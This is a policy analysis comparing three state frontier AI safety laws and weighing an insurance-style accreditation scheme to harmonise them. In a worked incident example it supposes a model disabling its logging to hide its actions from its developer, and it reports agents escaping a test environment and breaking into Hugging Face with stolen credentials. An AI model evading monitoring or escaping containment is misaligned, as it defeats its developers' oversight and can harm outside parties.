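Accredited states have also competed by offering lenient rules. From the early 2000s, life insurers began reinsuring policies with captives owned by their parent companies, often in states that welcomed captives, such as Vermont and South Carolina. Captives bring fees and jobs to a state, and accreditation's legal standards did not apply to most of them.

Suppose an insurer must hold $100 million in reserves for a group of policies. It reinsures them with a captive, which holds $60 million in bonds and a $40 million letter of credit guaranteed by the insurer's parent company. The insurer could not have counted the letter towards its own reserves, but because it has reinsured the policies, it can take credit for the full $100 million. The parent then has $40 million to use elsewhere. If the parent gets into financial trouble, the guarantee may fail just when the policyholders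 need it.

New York's financial regulator reported in 2013 that life insurers based in the state had done at least $48 billion of this business, and called for a national moratorium. Economists Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo, in *Shadow Insurance* (2016), estimated that US life insurers had $364 billion of liabilities with lightly regulated affiliates in 2012, up from $11 billion in 2002. The figure includes offshore affiliates as well as captives in US states. Insurers replied that the reserve rules required far more money than the policies were likely to cost, and many regulators agreed that the rules were too conservative. But the captives let only some insurers avoid the rules, with the approval of accredited departments, and left them in place for everyone else.

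Accreditation may have made it harder for other states to object. Under the Dodd-Frank rule on reinsurance credit, once an insurer's accredited home state had approved a captive arrangement, commissioners elsewhere had to accept the insurer's stated reserves even if they distrusted the arrangement. The NAIC adopted a guideline, effective in 2015, on the quality of the assets that must back new captive arrangements, but it did not impose a moratorium.

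## How far the state frontier AI laws differ

The fourth premise of the argument for copying accreditation is that state frontier AI laws differ enough to need harmonizing. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted such laws. All three cover the same companies and require much the same safety documents, largely because New York and Illinois reused California's text. They differ over deadlines, audits and registration, and none accepts a report filed in another state. For now, differences in what the laws require give the premise only weak support, though the paperwork gives it more.

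### What the three laws require

California's law came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

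The thresholds exclude nearly every company. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses outside estimates from May 2026, which put only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use.

All three laws aim at catastrophic risk, which they define in nearly identical words as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

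A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, secures its models against theft and manages risks from models it uses only internally. Like the ORSA Model Act, the laws leave the method to the company. With each new model, every frontier developer also publishes a short transparency report, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments.

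| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
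| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
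| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus fees | Disclosure statement every year, plus fees |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

In each state, the attorney general sues for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them.

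New York's amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), puts an office within the Department of Financial Services in charge. The department also regulates insurance in the state. The office reports to the department's superintendent, and the law firm Davis Polk described it as not yet named. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust is in charge, but that name does not appear in the amended Act.

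The laws differ most on audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit covers the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, so a developer with a weak framework could pass if it followed that framework.

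### How New York's bill became California's

New York's legislature originally passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning serious injury to 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It would also have required yearly safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Its threshold was $100 million in spending on computing power, with no revenue test.

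Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She wrote in her memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

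The amendment replaced the entire original article, and much of the new text comes from California's SB 53. SB 53 opens with a finding that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and the New York version makes the same claim for New York. The amendment also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

New York's law still differs from SB 53 in several ways. It keeps the 72-hour deadline from New York's original bill, adds the disclosure statement, which was in neither that bill nor SB 53, and lets the new office write rules, including further reporting requirements. It also has no whistleblower section. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists these among the remaining differences. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York left out the whistleblower section because its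 existing whistleblower laws may already apply.

They also write that Hochul gave no public reason for moving towards SB 53, and suggest that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. She did explain in her memorandum why she wanted changes, but many different texts could have addressed her complaint about vague wording. Political caution is a plausible reason for choosing one that another governor had already signed.

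New York aligned its law with California's in a little over three months, although no association could have punished it for refusing. The states that adopted the ORSA law took up to nine years. New York is only one case, and the bargain depended on a governor who could threaten a veto, but it shows that legislatures sometimes copy each other without an accreditation requirement.

Illinois then copied most of the same text and added more. SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law includes an audit requirement. California's legislature had added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York removed one after strong opposition, according to CSIS.

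### Bills that would have differed more

The enacted laws are similar partly because the bills that differ most from them have not become law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the companies that supply computing power. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined included the shutdown requirement.

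Two bills still pending when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026 differ on audits and on which developers they would cover. The Massachusetts bill (S. 2630) uses California's thresholds and leaves audits optional. Michigan's (H.B. 4668) would require audits and would apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing power for a single model and more than $100 million on all its models over a year. It could therefore cover companies that the three existing laws don't. The Michigan bill would also let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

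Utah legislators also introduced a bill that overlapped with SB 53, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. The bill had not become law by July 2026, when Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law.

Illinois also considered a very different approach. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could meet those conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or through a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026 and became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315 in May.

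### Conflicts, stricter rules and duplicate filings

Differences between two state laws are most serious when a company cannot obey both, for example if one required it to publish information that the other required it to keep secret. The three statutes contain no conflict of this kind. Their rules on what a company may redact from published documents are almost the same, and their confidentiality provisions restrict officials, not companies.

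Most of the differences are additional or stricter requirements, which a company can meet by following the strictest version everywhere:

- **Incident reports.** A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.
- **Frameworks.** California and Illinois ask a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy all three.
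- **Transparency reports.** Illinois wants the risk summaries in a format that computers can read, and nothing in the other two laws forbids that.
- **Whistleblowers.** A company can give its New York staff the protections that California and Illinois require.
- **Audits.** Only Illinois requires one, so a company needs only one auditor.

The last item, the Illinois audit, is probably the most expensive, but a company would pay the same for it if California and New York had no frontier AI laws. Differences between the laws would add to the cost if a second state required an audit with different rules, for example on who may serve as an auditor.

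Duplicate filings are the clearest cost of having three laws instead of one. Each state wants a summary of the company's risk assessments of its internally used models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois both want a disclosure statement with nearly the same contents, including the names of the company's main owners. A rough count for one large frontier developer in 2028 and 2029, assuming that it files quarterly and that nothing else changes, looks like this:

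| Filing | Under California's law alone | Under all three laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 8 | 24 |
| Disclosure statements | 0 | 3 |
| Audit reports sent to officials | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 29 |

Of the 21 extra filings, 16 could be copies of a document the company had already sent to California. Copies take little work, though each agency can ask its own questions about them. New York and Illinois also divide the cost of running their programmes among large developers, and because few companies qualify, each one's fee could be substantial.

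Some states' ORSA laws avoid this duplication by accepting a report already filed with another regulator. The AI laws don't accept reports filed in other states. They allow only a federal substitute, on terms that vary by state. California and New York may let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal standard, although New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois must designate any suitable federal standard that requires independent audits, and compliance with it can count towards the whole Act.

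A single mistake can also lead to penalties in more than one state. From 2028, a company that breaks its own published framework will violate all three laws. The maximum penalties add up to $3 million for a first violation in each state and $7 million for later violations.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large frontier developer's staff in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use a coding model that the company has not released. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity logs. By 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the security team has good reason to believe that the model disabled the logging during ordinary work to hide its actions from the company, and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The team confirms this on Monday 8 March.

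All three states count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. They make an exception for deception in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

| State | When the clock starts | Report due | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Reasonable belief, 3 March | 3 p.m., Saturday 6 March | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
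| Illinois | Reasonable belief, 3 March | 3 p.m., Saturday 6 March | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| California | Discovery, 3 or 8 March | 18 or 23 March | Office of Emergency Services |

California's deadline is uncertain because SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident. The company can avoid the question by reporting to all four offices on Saturday. One document should be enough, since all three states ask for the same facts: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company would have to report before confirming what happened, but all three laws let it file an amended report later.

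If the company instead waited until 18 March to report everywhere, it would be 12 days late in New York and Illinois. The maximum penalty for first violations would be $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

If the model ran only in San Francisco, the company might not owe New York a report, because New York's Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in that state. The incident-reporting sections in California and Illinois have no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the limit may help New York's law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that interfere too much with interstate trade.

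If the model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The three states' laws use the same wording for this requirement, so one call to the right agency might satisfy all three.

The laws are vaguer about what officials should do with a report. Each requires the state to review it, but Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California's law nor New York's explains how to analyse one. Nothing requires the three states to coordinate. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include agencies in other states. California and Illinois list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients, but don't mention other states. The three offices could therefore investigate the same incident separately and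 reach different conclusions.

### Whether this is a patchwork

Lawyers drew opposite conclusions from the Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client briefing from the law firm Skadden, says the law adds to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws" and emphasises the new audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they have effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

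Davis Wright Tremaine mostly compares the content of the laws, which is nearly the same from state to state, while the Skadden lawyers mostly look at how many state laws a company has to follow and what each new one adds. Both descriptions are accurate, and a company's legal department would have reason to care about both.

Phillips-Robins and Singer also compared the laws' content and found "overwhelming convergence" between California and New York. They concluded that developers did not yet face the large extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. They wrote in February 2026, before Illinois introduced compulsory audits, but the core duties they compared are the same in Illinois.

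CSIS compared a wider group of nine sets of rules: six state bills, including SB 1047 and the pending ones in Michigan and Massachusetts, a European code of practice, an international set of voluntary commitments and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. It found that nearly all of them call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and steps to reduce risk, but that they disagree on which companies, models, risks and harms to cover. Most of that disagreement comes from the European code and from bills that have not become law. The three enacted state laws are almost identical on those four points.

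CSIS mistakenly gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The state's Act sets 72 hours, so California is the only one of the three states with a longer deadline.

Complaints about a patchwork of state AI laws often cover much more than frontier AI. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, on subjects that include algorithmic discrimination and child safety, and a company that sells AI products nationally has good reason to worry about all of them. The three frontier laws are a small part of that total, so harmonising them would do little about the rest. The White House's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws left out a reference to SB 53 that had appeared in a leaked draft, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer.

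The stronger argument for coordinating these laws is that they could diverge. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations and the others did not, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would fall outside California's law but remain covered in New York and Illinois. The three laws share much of their wording, but the states have no counterpart to the NAIC or its manuals to keep them aligned when one state makes a change.

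## Whether accreditation could work for frontier AI laws

The argument for copying accreditation finally assumes that someone could penalize a state whose AI laws don't conform. At present the penalty would be weak. State frontier AI laws mostly require documents from developers, and a company can send one document to three agencies almost as easily as to one. If other states stopped accepting filings made in a developer's home state, the developer would have little reason to lobby that state's legislature to conform. Audits could change this, because a second or third audit under different rules would be expensive, much as repeated examinations would be for an insurer.

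### Proposals and existing groups

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI version of the NAIC, so neither state officials nor developers have had a chance to criticise the idea. Some proposals use parts of it. In 2024 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggested an AI Auditing Oversight Board to check outside auditors. Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) compared this board to the non-profit board that Congress set up to oversee company auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license private organisations to audit large developers. A new Virginia law, SB 384, directs state officials to study a similar scheme.

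Neither of two related proposals for AI regulation would accredit states. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) proposes strong federal standards that preserve state authority. A June 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment cites insurance as a precedent for regulating AI companies as businesses instead of regulating each model.

State lawmakers already have a group for AI policy, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. It had over 200 members from more than 45 states by October 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which convened it until February 2025. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy then took over, according to AI CERTs, a training vendor. In an open letter published by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, members wrote that when some of them write a model bill, it does not mean the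 rest endorse it. The group can circulate draft bills, but it has no procedure for adopting one.

Attorneys general are better organised. In November 2025 Derek Brown of Utah and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina announced a bipartisan AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025). The task force is meant to develop "basic safeguards" for developers and, according to JD Supra's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*, to provide a standing forum. Seven attorneys general and California's privacy agency also run a Consortium of State Privacy Regulators, IAPP reported in 2025.

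The agencies that receive filings under the frontier AI laws seem to have no association like the NAIC. New York's officials would at least be familiar with accreditation, because the state's AI office reports to the superintendent who also regulates insurance and is therefore a member of the NAIC.

### What insurance has and AI lacks

| Feature | Insurance | Frontier AI | Could states build it? |
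| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association of regulators with staff and income | NAIC | Groups of lawmakers and attorneys general, but none for the agencies in charge | Yes, with developers' fees |
| Licence | Required in each state | Registration in New York and Illinois | Only with a much heavier law |
| Home state | Legal domicile | None | Yes, by headquarters or by choice |
| Reliance on another state's work | Home state's examination | None | Once there is substantial work to rely on |
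| Cost that companies feel | Repeated examinations, loss of credit for reinsurance | Extra copies of documents | If several states require audits |
| Shared manuals and filings | Several manuals, central data filing | Similar statutes, separate filings | Yes, fairly easily |
| Federal threat | Takeover bills in the early 1990s | Strong, but aimed at strict state laws | No |

Insurance commissioners decide whether a company may sell in their state. New York and Illinois come closest to this kind of licensing for frontier AI, with what Cooley (2026) calls "registration-style disclosures". According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, Illinois addresses, owners and contacts,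 and does not involve an official judgement about safety. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

An AI developer's home state could not be its state of incorporation, because many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, which has no frontier AI law. The state where it has its headquarters would work better, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so California's Office of Emergency Services would become the lead supervisor for much of the industry. Most other states would have no large developer. The examination rule in insurance was supposed to make a state's own insurers lobby for accreditation, but a state without a frontier developer would have no local developer to lobby its legislature.

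It matters more that no state relies on another to supervise AI developers. States relied on one another to supervise insurers before accreditation existed, and accreditation was meant to make that safer. California, New York and Illinois each regulate AI developers directly, so a careless agency in one does not weaken the protection the other two provide. If the states adopted mutual recognition, a careless agency in one could weaken protection in the others, and accreditation would then have to solve that problem.

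A state's loss of accreditation therefore could not make a developer worse off than it is today, because the worst penalty would be having to file separately in every state, which developers already do. New York's insurers, by contrast, faced examinations that they had previously been spared, at least on paper.

Audits are the most likely source of a real penalty. Suppose five states each required a separate annual audit, at a hypothetical $3 million per audit. A developer would pay $15 million a year instead of $3 million. The extra $12 million is 2.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year but 0.06 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. The largest developers would probably mind the fees less than giving five outside firms access to unredacted safety documents.

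Laws on how companies train models would impose far higher costs. A developer cannot afford to train a separate model for each state, since even a second one would be "a billion dollar undertaking", according to the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. None of the three laws prescribes how to train a model. If one did, developers would have a strong reason to want uniformity, but they would probably ask Congress for it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026).

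Shared filings would be much easier to arrange. All three states ask for the same four facts about an incident, and in Illinois the agency itself must set up the reporting mechanism, so the agencies could probably agree on one form without new legislation. A shared manual would take longer. Developers must already explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, so an association could begin with guidance on which standards to consider.

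States face federal pressure over their AI laws, as they did over insurance regulation in the early 1990s, but in the opposite direction. Members of Congress then complained that states supervised insurers too weakly, and states could respond by tightening their rules. The Trump administration complains that state AI laws are too burdensome. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A state can respond by copying a modest law that has already survived, or by passing nothing. This pressure may make state laws more alike, but it gives the other 47 states no reason to enact one.

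In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general also asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately while keeping the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). By contrast, insurance commissioners built accreditation largely to keep Congress from regulating insurance, and states have no equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson Act to defend for AI.

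### A workable design

The nearest workable version would let a developer file once:

1. The states with frontier AI laws agree on a model text, starting from the wording they already share. They settle the differences that affect filings, such as the deadline for reporting an incident.
2. The agencies in charge form an association. It accredits a state if the state's law is substantially similar to the model and its agency reads what it receives and acts on it.
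3. Each developer has a lead state, which is the accredited state where it has its headquarters or, failing that, another accredited state that it names.
4. The developer sends its incident reports, risk summaries and any audit report to the lead state, which forwards copies the same day. Other accredited states accept these filings instead of demanding their own. They also accept a framework that meets the lead state's law.
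5. Every state keeps its power to ask questions, investigate and sue.
6. If a state loses accreditation, the others stop accepting filings made there.

The Illinois Act already gives developers credit for meeting a suitable federal standard. The legislature could extend that credit to developers that comply with the laws of other accredited states.

The deadlines have to match before recognition starts. Otherwise New York would have to accept reports that California companies filed after New York's own deadline.

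### If California declines to join

Suppose New York and Illinois accredit each other, California stays out, and each state keeps its own registration because states use it to collect fees. The table repeats the earlier count of what one large developer would file in 2028 and 2029 under this arrangement.

| Filing | Today's laws | All three states join | California stays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
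| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Disclosure statements | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Audit reports | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 13 | 21 |

If California refused, each developer would have to file eight extra copies over two years. If New York and Illinois refused to let a California company name one of them as its lead state, the company would file 29 documents, the same number as without the scheme. Neither outcome would lead a developer to lobby California's government.

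California could also keep its influence without joining. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer complained that one or two large states can in effect impose their standard on the whole country, because national companies must comply with the strictest rules. He was arguing against state regulation, but the same effect means California would not need an association. New York's long absence damaged the NAIC's claim to uniformity, and an AI association without California would have an even weaker claim because most of the companies are based there. The other members would probably have to accept California's text as their model, more or less as New York and Illinois have already done.

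### If most states have no frontier AI law

In August 2026 ARI counted three states with frontier safety statutes. A developer in a state without one makes no filing there for other states to accept or reject. Refusing accreditation to Texas, for example, would not change a Texas developer's obligations to California, New York and Illinois. Accreditation could align the laws of states that have chosen to legislate, but it could not make other states legislate. In insurance, by contrast, every state already had a department and solvency laws, and the ORSA Model Act added one more statute.

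It may not matter much if most states stay out. A published frontier AI framework covers a model wherever people use it, so residents of states without laws benefit from the three that have them. The main reason to want more states is that one of the three laws could be repealed or face an unfavourable court ruling. Insurance commissioners had a stronger reason, because guaranty funds give each state a direct interest in how well the others supervise insurers.

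Recognition could encourage weak laws. A state that wanted to attract developers might pass the minimum law needed for accreditation, supervise lightly and invite companies to name it as their lead state. Vermont and South Carolina attracted captive insurers in a similar way. The states could prevent this by allowing only a company's headquarters state to be its lead state, but then a company based in a state without a law would have no lead state.

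### If an accredited state does not enforce its law

The NAIC reviews insurance departments, which both examine companies and act against them. Under frontier AI laws, an agency receives the reports, but only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and private parties have no right to sue, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, and an association of agencies would have no authority over the attorneys general. The association could withdraw an agency's accreditation because the attorney general had brought no cases, but the agency could not fix the problem.

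The association would also struggle to tell whether a state was neglecting its law. If a state with two large developers brings no case in five years, the companies may have complied, or nobody may have checked. Reviewers could at least measure how quickly the agency read each report, as the NAIC does for ORSA filings. They could also give every agency the same fictional incident report and compare the responses, because they would learn more from this than from a few real files.

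Suppose a developer reports on a Saturday that a model disabled its own monitoring, and the lead state's agency does not open the report for ten days. If the other states have received copies, New York can call the company on Monday; otherwise, every state misses the report. The design therefore needs same-day forwarding, which would require amendments in California and Illinois, whose laws do not mention sharing reports with other states.

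But once every state receives a copy of every filing, the system is mostly a joint filing portal. Accreditation would add a check on whether each agency does its job, but if an agency failed, the penalty would fall on developers that had filed correctly.

Enforcement by other states limits the harm a lax lead state can do, because a developer could still be sued elsewhere. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI under laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. They did not need a frontier AI statute, and recognition of filings would not prevent such suits.

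### How long it would take

The NAIC's ordinary timetable leaves at least four full years between a model law's adoption and the date it becomes binding. Its waiver procedure has no minimum period. For an AI model law adopted in late 2026, the two routes would run roughly as follows.

| Step | Ordinary timetable | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association adopts the model law | Late 2026 | Late 2026 |
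| Discussion, testimony and first vote | 2027 | Not required |
| One-year exposure | 2028 | Not required |
| Final votes | Summer and fall 2029 | Spring 2027 at the earliest |
| Standard binds | 1 January 2032 | 1 January 2029 or 2030, allowing for legislative sessions |

The last date under the waiver is an estimate. States that legislate every year could pass the law in 2028. Texas and the other states that meet only in odd-numbered years would have little time left in their 2027 sessions after a spring vote, so 1 January 2030 is the earliest deadline that would be fair to every state. The NAIC's quickest recent example, the 2019 reinsurance revisions, took about three years, and the same pace here would also give a date around the end of 2029. The waiver would save two or three years.

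Both routes look slow compared with the technology. A model law that the NAIC adopted when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would become binding on 1 January 2028, and it would predate the 10^26 computing threshold, which CSIS traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. CSIS reports that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human direction. By 12 June the federal government had barred non-US citizens from using it. These events took about as long as the NAIC leaves between two national meetings.

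The NAIC's own work on AI has also been slow. It adopted principles for insurers in August 2020 and a model bulletin in December 2023, but in autumn 2025 regulators were still split over whether to write a model law (Hilton 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). In August 2026 Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, was still arguing for a model law, as Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global. But the NAIC says that over half the states have adopted the bulletin or something similar.

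An AI association could move faster if the statute were short and left details to a manual, because changes to the NAIC's manuals need no waiting period. The association could then revise the computing threshold in months. But this would let a body outside the legislature decide which companies the law covers, which is more power than the NAIC has ever taken through the ORSA manual.

### Objections and replies

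Few companies would fall under the programme. If, for illustration, ten developers split a cost of $5 million a year, each would pay $500,000. They could afford that, but an association that depended on ten companies for its funding might hesitate to anger any of them. The NAIC had similar trouble in the 1990s, when insurers withheld fees. An AI association could reduce this risk by having states collect the money, as New York and Illinois will do for their own costs. Having so few companies would also let reviewers read every file instead of a sample.

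The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Phillips-Robins and Singer question whether states have the capacity and understanding to enforce these laws. New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, and was still hiring lawyers for it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Private auditors will not fill the gap quickly. ARI writes that no independent market for checking developers exists yet and that governments must do the work at first. NAIC reviewers need at least seven years' experience in the field. The first frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, so nobody could meet a similar requirement for experience supervising developers under these laws before 2033.

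States could pool the experts they can find. One team of specialists working for every state would be cheaper and probably better than three small teams competing for the same people. This is the best argument for an association, but it isn't an argument for accreditation, because the states could hire the team jointly without accrediting anybody.

Uniformity might also preserve an early, weak rule. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed computing threshold could become obsolete and miss smaller models with worrying capabilities, according to a July review of state bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Illinois Act's definition of a critical safety incident may already be too narrow. According to the Illinois attorney general, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the Act, loss of control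 counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in would have to qualify some other way, for example because the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether it qualifies, and a state that wanted to require reports of such break-ins should be free to do so.

Defenders can reply that the laws are deliberately flexible. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A company can update its framework without waiting for a legislature. Accreditation standards are also minimums, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement and another state could define incidents more broadly.

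But mutual recognition weakens that reply. If Illinois had to accept a California company's compliance with California law, the company could skip the Illinois audit, and the minimum would become the most that any state could demand. To prevent this, states would have to limit recognition to the duties they all impose and keep enforcing any extra ones. That would protect experiments but give up much of the saving, since the audit is probably the most expensive duty.

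The last objection is that a private body would again write law. States could avoid the worst of this by adopting fixed editions of a manual and having a public agency approve each new one. New York's office can already make rules, so it could put each edition through the state's rulemaking procedure. There would still be no independent reviewer unless the states gave that job to someone outside the association. These precautions would also slow updates, which would remove one of the main reasons for having a manual.

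### Why three states may not need accreditation

A small group of states can coordinate without an association or accreditation program. Officials from three states can settle most questions on a conference call and sign one memorandum on a common form, shared copies and notice of proposed changes. An association makes sense for fifty states because the number of agreements grows quickly if every pair of states with a law needs its own. Three states would need three agreements, ten would need 45 and fifty would need 1,225.

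The record so far supports this, since New York and Illinois aligned their laws with California's without an association. Illinois also barred its cities from writing their own frontier AI rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so its cities do not add to the number of governments that must coordinate.

Nobody can hold a state to informal coordination. California could still change its definitions, or New York its reporting rules, without the other states' consent. A memorandum could require each state to warn the others of a change, but not to wait for them. Accreditation would work no better for now, because the consequence for California of ignoring it would be small, a matter of eight documents.

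The balance would shift toward accreditation if perhaps ten or more states passed frontier AI laws and several of them required audits. Developers would then have compliance costs worth reducing, agencies would have each other's work to rely on, and officials would have too many counterparts to coordinate with by phone. Michigan's pending bill and Virginia's study could move states in that direction. Audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, so the states have time to agree on who may conduct audits and what an audit must cover before a second state writes different rules.

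## Other routes to uniform frontier AI rules

State frontier AI laws could also be made uniform without accreditation. Congress or the president could impose uniformity on the states, or the states could reach it themselves through a compact, a uniform act, or copying one another's laws. Each route can be judged by how soon its rules would bind developers, how alike they would be across the country, whether a state could go further, and whether elected legislators would control the content.

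### Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

In 2025, Congress considered preempting state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

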